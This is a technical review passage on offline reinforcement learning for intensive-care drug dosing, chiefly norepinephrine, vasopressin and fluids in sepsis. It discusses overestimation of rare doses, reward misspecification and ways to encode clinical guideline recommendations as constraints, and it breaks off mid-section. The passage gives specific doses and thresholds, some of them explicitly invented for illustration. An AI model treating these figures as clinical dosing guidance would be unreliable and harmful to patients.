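# Clinical Guidelines as Safety Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Drug Dosing

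## Offline reinforcement learning for drug dosing and its unsafe recommendations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of past records, without new trials. It produces a policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded state to a treatment or to probabilities over treatments. Researchers have used it to derive dosing policies for intensive care, covering blood-pressure drugs, intravenous fluids, insulin, heparin and sedatives, which doctors adjust repeatedly over hours or days.

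Dosing policies learned through offline reinforcement learning sometimes recommend dangerous doses. Clinical practice guidelines already contain much of the knowledge needed to rule out those doses. These guidelines are published sets of treatment recommendations, usually graded separately for strength and quality of evidence. A recommendation can become a constraint, a condition the policy must meet even when breaking it would earn more reward. The need for constraints is clearest in sepsis, the condition on which researchers have tried these methods most.

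### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. Besides antibiotics, the two main treatments are intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The usual first vasopressor is norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline). Doctors infuse it continuously into a vein, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). They adjust the dose according to the mean arterial pressure, which is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). In septic shock, blood pressure stays too low even after fluids, and the patient depends on a vasopressor.

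In a hypothetical case, an 80 kg adult in septic shock has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg, low enough that a doctor would want to raise it. The patient is receiving norepinephrine at 0.30 µg/kg/min, or 24 µg/min at this body weight. A learned policy without constraints proposes 0.90 µg/kg/min, or 72 µg/min.

Learning from data is attractive partly because it is hard to establish whether any particular dose is right. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, started from the observation that septic patients respond very differently to the same intervention and that there is no universally agreed treatment. Their group's work and much of what followed used MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database of anonymised hospital records open to researchers. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning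 For Sepsis Treatment*, used MIMIC records from 19,633 septic patients and divided each stay into four-hour windows. They averaged repeated measurements within a window, filled gaps by interpolation or from similar patients, and kept at most the first 21 windows, about three and a half days.

Huang and colleagues define the state as 38 features from one window of the patient's record, covering demographics, vital signs and laboratory values, which a neural network compresses into a shorter summary. The action is the fluid dose and the vasopressor dose for that window. Earlier studies had sorted each drug's doses into five bins. The top vasopressor bin ran from 0.45 to 189.08 µg/kg/min, though the upper end is almost certainly a recording error. A recommendation of 0.90 for the example patient would have fallen in the same bin as a dose two hundred times larger. They therefore let the policy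 output any number in a continuous range.

The reward is a score for how well things went in the window. Huang and colleagues built theirs on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which rises as organs fail:

$$r(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -0.25\,\tanh(\mathrm{SOFA}_t - 6) \;-\; 0.2\,(\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1} - \mathrm{SOFA}_t)$$

The first term penalises severe current illness, and the second rewards improvement. The reward is about +0.15 if the score falls from 10 to 8 over a window, and about −0.65 if it rises from 10 to 12. The dose has little direct effect on the reward. The original SOFA score does count vasopressors, but it gives the maximum circulation points at any norepinephrine dose above 0.1 µg/kg/min, so tripling the example patient's dose from 0.30 to 0.90 does not change the score. Any harm from the higher dose would affect the reward only after it impaired other organs.

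A learner sums these rewards over the stay, discounting later ones by a factor γ (0.99 per window here), and searches for the policy with the highest expected total. To compare doses, it estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward after giving dose $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

The four-hour window is a contested convention. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) argue that averaging irregular events into fixed windows produces a smoothed, fictional version of the clinical situation. A patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers within one window may look steady in the record. Frost and Harris also found, on insulin data, that the same algorithm could learn a different policy when it used the actual timing of events. Most of the sepsis literature still uses fixed windows.

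### Why rare doses look too good

A program can learn a game by trial and error over several million plays, but no hospital can allow it to experiment with doses on patients. It must therefore learn only from records of what doctors did.

The training records contain many more examples of some doses than others. Thousands of time windows may show norepinephrine at 0.1 or 0.2 µg/kg/min, while only a handful may show 0.9 in a patient with a particular blood pressure, kidney function and lactate level. States or doses with too few training records to support an estimate are called out-of-distribution, but a neural network still produces estimates for them by extrapolating.

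Extrapolation alone would produce errors in both directions. What turns them into a systematic bias is the way the learner computes action values. Standard Q-learning, the method underneath most of this work, relies on the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

In words, a dose's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best dose available in the next state $s'$. Taking the maximum of estimated values tends to overestimate the value of that best dose. Suppose ten doses in the next state all have a true value of 1.0, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −0.3 and +0.3. The largest estimate will average about 1.25. The learner uses this inflated estimate to update the value of the previous state, and the error then spreads to earlier states. Rare doses have larger estimation errors than well-recorded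 ones, so they more often have the highest estimate by chance.

A learner that could act on its estimates would give the overrated dose, see the poor result and correct the value, but an offline learner cannot. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) explain that methods designed for learners that keep collecting data can overestimate unseen combinations of state and action when trained on records alone, and can then select unacceptable or even unsafe treatments. They add that most treatment studies up to then had used these methods.

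Continuous doses make the problem worse. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), the method that Huang and colleagues adapted, trains two networks. The first estimates the action value of any dose, and the second outputs a dose, which training shifts toward doses that the first scores higher. If the first network overrates doses around 0.90 for patients like the one above, that error will move the second network's output toward those doses.

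The same weakness affects testing. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions that others made. It has become the de facto standard for judging these policies because prospective trials are scarce, although Frost and Harris warn that it can hide poor behaviour. Huang and colleagues used it to evaluate four policies: their own, the clinicians', a random one, and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. The no-treatment policy scored slightly higher than both the clinicians' policy and the learned one. Huang and colleagues attribute this implausible result to extrapolation error. The result also shows that the error can favour too little treatment as easily as too much. Several earlier sepsis policies had recommended minimal doses for the sickest patients.

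Offline methods can limit overestimation by keeping the policy close to what the records support. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the clinician's dose, and other methods lower the estimated value of rare actions. This is only a partial remedy, because how often a dose appears in the records is incomplete evidence of whether it is medically acceptable. Nambiar and colleagues note that past prescriptions reflect patients' preferences, shortage of time, limited experience and conflicting trial evidence as well as good judgement, so much so that suboptimal treatments can outnumber good ones. A policy that stays close to such records repeats common mistakes and may avoid a sound treatment that few doctors used.

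### Excessive doses and abrupt changes

In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) propose inferring constraints from clinicians' records. They give excessive doses and abrupt changes as examples of the unsafe treatment that reinforcement learning can recommend, and say this often happens because the learner does not account for common-sense constraints. For example, doctors know without being told that an infusion should not triple without a good reason, but a reward based on organ failure does not include that rule.

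Abrupt dose changes can be dangerous in themselves. Cutting a vasopressor quickly can make blood pressure plunge, and increasing it quickly can drive blood pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. To address this danger, Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that compares the policy's dose for the next window with the dose the clinician gave in the current one. It penalises a large jump even when the jump's estimated action value is high.

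The policy they trained recommended large vasopressor doses less often than the clinicians did, and their abstract describes the results as matching clinician performance. Offline learning therefore doesn't always produce a policy that overdoses. But the penalty is only weighed against the action value during training, and no dose is forbidden outright. If the network overestimates the value of a high dose by enough for some unusual patient, the policy can still recommend it. Moderate recommendations across a whole test set are weak evidence that the policy will be safe for that patient.

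It is also not obvious where a prohibition should start. The earlier sepsis studies used five bins, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses given, so about a quarter of the vasopressor doses in those records were above 0.45 µg/kg/min. Doctors presumably gave these high doses to patients in whom lower doses had failed. Thresholds can also miss large relative changes. Suppose a hospital flagged every norepinephrine dose above 0.70 µg/kg/min and every change of more than 0.70 between windows (both numbers are invented). The proposed dose of 0.90 for the example patient would be flagged as excessive, but the increase from 0.30 would not be flagged as abrupt because it is only 0.60, even though it triples the infusion in one decision.

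### When the reward itself is wrong

Even if the records were rich enough to give accurate action values everywhere, the policy would maximise a reward that might still leave out something that matters.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) tested this directly in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a later edition of the database, to train two policies to recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The policies used the same networks and data but different rewards. One was rewarded only for low reported pain. The other was also penalized for death up to 30 days after discharge, with death weighted ten times as heavily as pain.

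They then scored how closely the doctors' recorded doses matched each policy's recommendations in the fifth of stays held out of training. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), while closer agreement with the policy that also counted deaths was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed on patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy tended to recommend more opioid and less propofol, and the other policy tended to recommend the reverse.

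This evidence is only suggestive. Sicker patients receive different drugs and also die more often, so agreement with a policy that resembles the treatment of very sick patients will correlate with death even if that treatment is harmless. Huang and colleagues had the same problem in sepsis, where plots of mortality against agreement looked similar for their learned policy and for a policy of never treating. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and observational, and the effects modest. The mechanism they describe is still plausible, because a policy rewarded only for relieving pain is not penalized for choosing a drug whose harm appears after discharge.

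A single maximum dose for all patients could easily fail to prevent the problem seen in the study. On average, both policies stayed within the range of doses that clinicians ordinarily give, but the pain-only policy differed in which patients received the heavier opioid dosing. A useful rule would have to take the patient's condition into account, as guidelines for frail patients do.

### From rewards to constraints

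One response is to keep adding penalties to the reward, as the sedation study did with mortality. A penalty has a price, though, and a policy will pay it whenever the expected gain elsewhere is larger. The usual way to express a requirement that is not for sale is the constrained Markov decision process, a model in which the policy maximises expected reward while its expected total cost stays under a budget:

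$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the treatment in window $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The cost function $c$ is positive when a constraint is broken and zero otherwise, and $d$ is the budget. Since $c$ depends on both state and treatment, it can express a maximum dose or a minimum blood pressure. Each rule has its own inequality, with a separate cost function and budget.

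The constraint limits the expected cost, which is an average across patients. Suppose the cost is 1 for every window in which norepinephrine exceeds some limit, with no discounting. A budget of 0.1 then permits one patient in ten to spend one window above the limit, or one patient in a hundred to spend ten windows there. Nambiar and colleagues suggest a budget of zero for strict safety guidelines, which rules out violations in any patient because costs are never negative. But an offline learner has to estimate the average cost from the same uneven records that distorted its estimate of the reward, so an estimated cost of zero does not guarantee that the true cost is zero.

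The formula also doesn't specify where $c$ comes from or when it takes effect. Researchers have supplied guideline knowledge to dosing systems in three ways. Developers can write fixed limits and apply them when the policy acts, using an action filter that removes or replaces any dose that breaks a rule. They can build costs into training, so the policy learns to avoid violations while it learns to dose. Or they can have the system retrieve the relevant guideline passages for each decision and give them to a language model along with the patient's data.

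## Turning guideline recommendations into checkable constraints

Clinicians write guideline recommendations for other clinicians, who can use their training and the context to fill in what a sentence leaves open. A program can't fill those gaps, so it needs a named measurement, a unit, a time period and a list of exceptions to check a dose against a recommendation. Fixed limits and the cost functions used in training both depend on translating recommendations into this form. So does any test of a system that retrieves guideline text, since somebody has to check whether its recommendations follow the guideline.

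The translation has seven steps:

1. Select a recommendation that bears on a decision the policy makes.
2. Read its strength and the certainty of the evidence behind it.
3. Decide whether it limits an action or describes a desired state of the patient.
4. Fix the variables, units, time window and exceptions.
5. Choose between a hard constraint, which allows no violations, and a soft one, which puts a price or a budget on them.
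6. Settle conflicts with other recommendations.
7. Record where each part of the rule came from.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a joint project of the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), publishes international guidelines on sepsis. The current edition is from 2026. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* how a 69-person panel wrote it, and SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) gives the wording and grades of the edition's 129 statements.

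### Choosing and grading a recommendation

The panel grades each recommendation by its strength and by the certainty of the evidence, which ranges from high to very low. A strong recommendation, worded "we recommend", means that nearly every patient in the situation should receive the treatment, or avoid it. A conditional recommendation (called weak in earlier editions), worded "we suggest", means that the right choice may vary with the patient's values, the circumstances and the hospital's resources.

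Developers need to read both the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of its evidence, because the two can differ. The panel strongly recommends giving antimicrobials within about an hour of recognising septic shock, although the evidence has very low certainty. It only suggests adding vasopressin to norepinephrine, on evidence of moderate certainty. Strength matters more for enforcement, and Prescott and colleagues warn that conditional recommendations are less likely to suit "rigid performance metrics or enforcement".

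Some statements should never become constraints. Where evidence is limited, the panel sometimes adds a note headed "In our practice" that describes what its members do, and it says explicitly that these notes are not guidance. In other statements, the panel concludes only that the evidence is insufficient.

Most of the remaining recommendations do not apply to a policy that sets a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose. The panel's recommendation against starches as resuscitation fluids, for example, would never apply to the sepsis policies described so far, because they set the amount of fluid and not the type. It would otherwise make an excellent hard constraint, since it is strong, rests on high-certainty evidence and limits an action that a program can check from the name of the fluid. Three recommendations do apply to these policies, but they are harder to translate into constraints.

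### The pressure target

For adults with septic shock, the panel recommends "an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg over higher MAP targets" (MAP is mean arterial pressure). This is a strong recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence. Because clinicians can't hold a patient at exactly 65, the panel advises keeping the pressure within a reasonable range, for example within 5 mm Hg of the target. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests a range of 60–65 mm Hg over higher ranges, a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

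The panel's advice concerns too much pressure support as well as too little, so a rule that only keeps the pressure at 65 mmHg or above would not catch excess support. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* summarises the 2026 recommendation as a pressure of at least 65 mmHg, which omits the comparison with higher targets.

A more faithful rule is: *if an adult has septic shock, then the mean arterial pressure should be at least 60 mmHg, and while a vasopressor is running it should be no more than 70, or 65 in patients aged 65 or older.* For older patients, the range of 60–65 satisfies both recommendations. The upper limit applies only during vasopressor treatment, since a patient whose pressure is 85 without drugs has broken no rule. As a cost function:

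$$c_{\text{pressure}} = \max(0,\;60-m) \;+\; \mathbf{1}[n>0]\,\max(0,\;m-u)$$

Here $m$ is the mean arterial pressure, $n$ is the current norepinephrine dose (standing in for any vasopressor), and $u$ is 70 or 65 depending on age. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The example patient, at 58 mmHg, has a cost of 2 at any adult age, compared with 7 under the floor-only version. The difference matters more for a 70-year-old at 62 mmHg on norepinephrine. That patient is inside the range the panel suggests but would violate the floor-only rule, which would push the policy to raise the dose.

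This state constraint can't be a hard one, even though the recommendation behind it is strong. The example patient already violates it when the policy chooses a dose, and no dose can change a pressure that has already been measured. The present cost is 2 whether the policy proposes 0.30 µg/kg/min or 0.90. The constraint can affect the choice only through a prediction of the next pressure, and because the patient is below the range, it favours a higher dose. It would count against 0.90 only if a model predicted that this dose would raise the pressure above the upper limit.

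A developer also has to choose the time window, because the panel calls the target "initial" without giving a number of hours. The guideline doesn't specify whether to use the four-hour average, which can hide a brief collapse, or the lowest reading, so the developer has to choose that too.

### The initial fluid volume

For adults with septic shock, or with poor blood supply to the organs because of sepsis, the panel suggests giving at least 30 mL/kg of intravenous crystalloid (a salt solution) in the first three hours. The recommendation is conditional and the certainty low. It limits an action, although the action accumulates over several decisions. As a rule: *if three hours have passed since clinicians recognised the shock, then the patient should have received at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram, unless a clinician has recorded a reason for giving less.* Leaving the exception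 aside, the cost is:

$$c_{\text{fluid}} = \mathbf{1}[h=3]\,\max\left(0,\;30-\frac{V}{w}\right)$$

where $h$ is the number of hours since recognition, $V$ is the volume given so far in millilitres and $w$ is the body weight in kilograms.

For an 80 kg patient, the minimum is 2,400 mL. If the patient had received 1,600 mL by the third hour, the cost would be 10. But the panel calls for adjusted or ideal body weight when the body mass index is above 30, which at 80 kg means a height below about 1.63 m. An 80 kg woman who is 1.60 m tall has an ideal weight of about 52 kg by a common formula, so her minimum falls to roughly 1,570 mL. A program therefore needs the patient's height to apply the rule correctly.

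The fluid rule is also hard to check because the sepsis datasets described earlier divide each stay into four-hour windows, and a three-hour total can't be calculated from a four-hour sum. Intensive-care records may also omit fluid given by an ambulance crew or emergency department, in which case the program would report a shortfall that never happened. The example patient is already on a substantial vasopressor dose and has probably passed the third hour, so the fluid rule is unlikely to affect this decision.

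The fluid recommendation also conflicts with ESICM's own guideline, although ESICM co-sponsors the Surviving Sepsis Campaign. ESICM suggests giving *up to* 30 mL/kg in the initial phase. Enforcing both recommendations as hard constraints would leave 2,400 mL as the only permissible volume for the example patient.

Two expert groups could disagree because the evidence doesn't settle whether 30 mL/kg should be a floor or a ceiling. Prescott and colleagues state that no prospective trial has compared different initial volumes in sepsis. In records from 612 US hospitals, patients who received a moderate volume (a median of 4.0 L) had lower mortality than those who received 1.6 L or 6.1 L. In a trial in Zambia, patients treated under a resuscitation protocol received a median of 3.5 L in the first six hours and 48.1% died, compared with 2.0 L and 33% under usual care. But the protocol volume came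 to at least 70 mL/kg, far more than either guideline suggests. These results are evidence only against extreme volumes. The hospital's own clinicians should choose which guideline governs. Until they do, a program can reasonably do no more than flag volumes far from 30 mL/kg in either direction.

### When to add vasopressin

Vasopressin raises blood pressure through different receptors from norepinephrine, so adding it can avoid the need for a higher norepinephrine dose. The panel suggests adding it for adults with septic shock "on escalating doses of norepinephrine". The recommendation is conditional, with moderate certainty, and gives no numerical threshold for the dose.

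The 2021 edition did suggest a threshold for adding vasopressin, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25–0.5 µg/kg/min. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* reports that this range came from expert practice, not randomised trials. The example patient, at 0.30 µg/kg/min, falls within the range, so a developer who kept the old numbers would still have to choose a single cutoff before the rule gave an answer.

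The current wording needs a definition of "escalating". One possibility is: *if an adult with septic shock is due for a norepinephrine increase of more than $\delta$, then the plan should include vasopressin.* With $n'$ and $v'$ as the proposed doses of norepinephrine and vasopressin:

$$c_{\text{vasopressin}} = \mathbf{1}[\,n'-n>\delta\,]\;\mathbf{1}[\,v'=0\,]$$

Suppose the developers set $\delta$ at 0.05 µg/kg/min, an invented figure. The proposal for the example patient raises norepinephrine by 0.60, so it has a cost of 1 unless it also includes vasopressin. Many published policies output a single vasopressor dose that does not distinguish between the two drugs, so they cannot specify the vasopressin that this rule requires.

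The last step is to record the origin of each part. For the vasopressin rule the record might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with septic shock | 2026 guideline |
| Trigger | Norepinephrine increase above 0.05 µg/kg/min in one decision | Developers' definition of "escalating" |
| Required action | Add vasopressin | 2026 guideline |
| Vasopressin dose | Local standard dose | Hospital protocol |
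| Exception | If vasopressin is unavailable, add epinephrine | 2026 guideline, remark on epinephrine |
| Grades | Conditional, moderate certainty | 2026 guideline |
| Enforcement | Prompt to the clinician | Hospital and developers |

The only number in the trigger is the developers' own. Without the record, a later reader could easily take 0.05 for the panel's figure.

None of the three rules stops the policy from tripling the norepinephrine dose. The pressure rule supports an increase, the fluid rule probably no longer applies, and the vasopressin rule allows 0.90 µg/kg/min if vasopressin is also given. These recommendations provide treatment targets and triggers for adding drugs, but no maximum norepinephrine dose. A developer who wants a maximum has to take it from a source other than the guideline, such as a hospital protocol, infusion pump limits, a pharmacist's judgement or the range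 of doses in the data, any of which may be a sound basis for a limit.

### Limits that the cited guideline may not set

Published studies do not always keep that distinction. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a sepsis policy, OGSRL, under two state constraints. Oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, had to stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 mL/kg per hour. The paper cites the 2016 edition of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign for the oxygen limit and a summary of a kidney guideline from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) for the urine limit.

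The oxygen limit, a minimum saturation of 92%, does not appear to be among the cited 2016 recommendations on breathing support, which cover matters such as the volume and pressure of each mechanical breath and turning patients face down. The figure does appear in the Campaign's separate 2020 COVID-19 guideline, as the saturation below which its panel suggested starting oxygen.

The 2026 edition also does not support 92% as a floor. For sepsis patients whose lungs are failing to supply enough oxygen, its panel suggests either a higher or a lower target, depending on the patient and the available resources. Most of the trials behind that suggestion used a lower target of about 90–93% and a higher one of at least 96%. A doctor who deliberately kept such a patient at 91% would be following the guideline but violating the OGSRL constraint. The policy also has limited ability to satisfy the constraint,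 because it controls only fluids and vasopressors, while saturation depends heavily on the oxygen supply and ventilator settings.

The urine limit does come from the kidney guideline, but as a diagnostic criterion. KDIGO counts urine output below 0.5 mL/kg per hour for six hours, which is less than 240 mL in total for the example patient, as one sign of acute kidney injury. It does not tell doctors to restore urine output by whatever treatment works. A constraint that treats the limit as a target could encourage the policy to give more fluid to a patient who already has too much.

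Yan and colleagues also changed the time period to four-hour windows, so one window with 150 mL of urine would put the example patient below the limit of 160 mL without meeting the six-hour criterion. Clinicians do sometimes use urine output to guide treatment. Prescott and colleagues mention it as one of the guides an expert panel suggested where hospitals can't measure lactate. The limit is therefore clinically reasonable as a warning sign, but the kidney guideline's criterion is for diagnosis, and a developer should label the constraint accordingly.

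### Why a conditional recommendation makes a poor hard constraint

A hard constraint treats every exception allowed by a conditional recommendation as an error. Prescott and colleagues write that most patients would want a conditionally recommended treatment but a substantial proportion would not, and that further research may change such recommendations. The vasopressin recommendation illustrates the risk of hard-coding them, because a large reinforcement learning study has since favoured a different starting point from the one in the 2021 edition.

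In the Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS), published in *JAMA* in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin. The design and results below come from a CHEST Physician news report, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. The records covered 14,453 patients with septic shock in 232 US hospitals. The researchers divided each stay into one-hour steps, from one hour after the onset of shock until the patient recovered from shock, left intensive care or reached 120 hours. Each step had 14 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses. The researchers learned the rule from about 3,600 of the patients and evaluated it on the others.

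The learned rule started vasopressin in far more patients than the doctors did, and at a lower norepinephrine dose:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours after onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

A hard constraint based on the 2021 threshold, blocking vasopressin below a norepinephrine dose of 0.25, would have blocked at least half of the starts that the learned rule recommended. A constraint requiring vasopressin from 0.25 upwards would have marked at least half of the doctors' starts as late. For the example patient, at 0.30, the learned rule would probably have started vasopressin already, while a typical doctor in these hospitals would not yet have done so. It isn't clear that either would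 be wrong.

Replacing 0.25 with the newer 0.20 would repeat the mistake. Patients whose treatment agreed with the learned rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73–0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise have died, this odds ratio corresponds to about 35% dying. That would be a large benefit if vasopressin caused it, as the news report's headline implies. But doctors, not the researchers, chose the treatment, and the records only partly capture their reasons.

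Natalie Achamallah, the intensive-care physician interviewed by CHEST Physician, attributes part of the variation to local habits. Some hospitals, for instance, require a line into a central vein first, which can delay the drug. If the hospitals that start vasopressin early are also better at other parts of sepsis care, their patients will do better even if starting early has no effect. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded variables such as lactate, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient is getting worse. Agreement with the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), a difference so large that unmeasured differences between the patients plausibly explain part of it.

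The data may also lack support for the rule's recommendations. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients and doctors gave it to 31%, so if both figures describe the same patients, at least 56% never received a drug that the rule would have given them. Any estimate of how they would have fared with it is extrapolated from other patients.

Randomised trials have not settled whether to start vasopressin early. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes the VASST trial, which randomised 778 patients to norepinephrine alone or with low-dose vasopressin and found no overall survival benefit. Among patients with less severe shock, 35.8% of those given vasopressin had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those given norepinephrine alone, which fits the idea of starting early. But *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic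 shock* notes that nobody has confirmed this subgroup result, and that a later trial, VANISH, found no kidney benefit but could not rule one out. The evidence review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* also finds no consistent reduction in deaths, although vasopressin may make one heart-rhythm disorder less common.

Achamallah concludes that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at this decision. She also concludes that patients do better when vasopressin starts at much lower norepinephrine doses, which she finds reassuring about her current practice. The first conclusion is sound. The observational data are too weak to establish the second, though it is a reasonable hypothesis for a trial. For now, the evidence justifies prompting the clinician to consider vasopressin. It might also justify a small penalty during training, if the developers check how much the penalty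 changes the policy. It does not justify a rule that overrides the clinician or blocks the policy.

### Machine-readable guidelines

Standards organisations have worked for many years on translating guidelines into rules that software can check, mostly so that hospital software can show reminders to doctors. One of them, Health Level Seven (HL7), maintains Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a format for exchanging patient records. In FHIR, a blood pressure reading has a standard code, a value, a unit and a time, and an infusion has a drug code and a rate. A developer can therefore write a rule about mean arterial pressure without knowing what each hospital's database calls it.

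HL7 also maintains Clinical Quality Language, in which developers write conditions on such data. The vasopressin rule might look like this:

```
define "Vasopressin due":
  "Septic shock"
    and "Norepinephrine proposed" - "Norepinephrine now" > 0.05 'ug/kg/min'
    and not "Vasopressin in plan"
```

Each name in double quotation marks refers to a definition elsewhere in the file. "Septic shock", for example, would have its own list of diagnosis codes or measurements. The condition is true exactly when the vasopressin cost is 1, so a developer can use it directly as a cost function.

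Explicit units prevent dangerous errors in comparing doses. The example patient receives 0.30 µg/kg/min, or 24 µg/min, and a program that compared the bare number 24 with a threshold of 0.25 would flag the dose as almost a hundred times too high. Clinical Quality Language returns no value when the units don't match or when a measurement needed for the answer is missing. Software that treats "no value" as "no violation" will therefore approve a dose without checking it.

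The World Health Organization (WHO) built a longer process around these standards in its SMART guidelines, introduced in 2021. Experts first turn the narrative recommendation into an operational version with data items, decision tables and workflows, which clinicians can review without reading code. Developers then turn this into a machine-readable version, typically in FHIR and Clinical Quality Language, and then into working software. A final stage allows for algorithms that learn from data. WHO has concentrated on areas such as antenatal care, HIV and immunisation, so a developer of a sepsis policy can borrow the method but will probably find few ready-made rules.

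These standards require a developer to write down every threshold, but they don't supply thresholds that are missing from the guideline. The developer would still have to make up the 0.05 in the example if the rule were written in Clinical Quality Language.

### Translation by language model

Writing such rules by hand is slow, and a language model can draft them much faster. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of recommendations as runnable programs to train a medical language model on the decision logic of guidelines. Their paper, *MedGuideX*, represents each recommendation as a function $Y=f(X)$, where $X$ is a set of patient variables and $Y$ is the action that the guideline prescribes. The function follows a decision tree, with conditions such as "age ≥ 65" at the branches and a recommendation at the end of each path.

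The researchers began with 37,970 documents and kept 841 after removing duplicates, incomplete texts and sources from outside the United States, since recommendations vary between countries. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations and recorded the patients, condition, action, exceptions and, where available, evidence grade for each. The researchers discarded 827 that had no concrete condition and action, along with 127 near-duplicates. The remaining 3,796 became decision trees. A language model then checked whether each tree was complete, its conditions were clear, every branch led to an output and the source text supported every variable. About a quarter failed, leaving 2,800. Of these, 2,793 became Python functions that passed tests of whether they ran on sample patients and agreed with their trees.

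Shen and colleagues made training questions by running the functions on invented patients and using the outputs as the correct answers. They produced 4,963 ordinary questions and 5,028 counterfactual ones, in which one fact about the patient changes and another stays hidden. A counterfactual question about the vasopressin rule, for instance, might state that the function's output was "add vasopressin" but hide whether the patient was already receiving it. The model would have to infer that the patient was not, then work out what the recommendation would have been if the norepinephrine dose had been steady.

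They used these questions to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters. They first trained it on worked answers to both kinds of question, then used reinforcement learning on the ordinary ones, rewarding answers that matched the function's output. Its average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training the same model on raw guideline text lowered the average to 48.5%, so the explicit decision structure seems to have helped.

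Two practising physicians also compared MedGuideX's explanations with those of GPT-5.0, a much larger model, on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Across four aspects of reasoning quality, the physicians preferred MedGuideX in 93 judgements and GPT-5.0 in 28, with 39 ties.

These results support using the functions as training material but are weak evidence that any particular function is a correct constraint. Three of the benchmarks test diagnosis and the fourth consists of exam questions, so none measures whether a dose complies with a guideline. The physicians judged the trained model's explanations, while the checks Shen and colleagues describe for the functions were all automated. Those checks are good at catching code that crashes or a branch that leads nowhere, but a misreading of the guideline could pass them all. For example, a function that turned the pressure recommendation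 into "at least 65 mmHg" would run without errors, agree with its own tree and use only variables that appear in the guideline.

A dosing policy needs perhaps a dozen rules, so clinicians can compare each one with the guideline sentence it came from. They can also test each rule on patients near its limits, such as the 70-year-old at 62 mmHg, whose case would reveal the error in the pressure rule.

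## Fixed dose limits applied when the policy acts

The simplest way to enforce a rule that clinicians have approved is to check each recommendation before it leaves the system. Developers add a short program to do this and leave the trained policy unchanged, so a hospital could use this method even with a policy it had bought and could not retrain.

A cap is a maximum dose. A step limit is the largest change from the current dose allowed in one decision. A list of forbidden actions rules out particular treatments for particular patients, such as a drug that is dangerous for people with poor kidney function. The action filter is the program that enforces these limits.

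If the policy outputs a single number, the filter usually moves a forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one (clipping). If the policy estimates an action value for each of a fixed set of options, the filter can choose the permitted option with the highest value.

The table shows how clipping affects the dose of 0.90 µg/kg/min proposed for the example patient, who weighs 80 kg and is receiving 0.30 µg/kg/min. The limits are invented because the Surviving Sepsis Campaign gives no maximum dose for norepinephrine.

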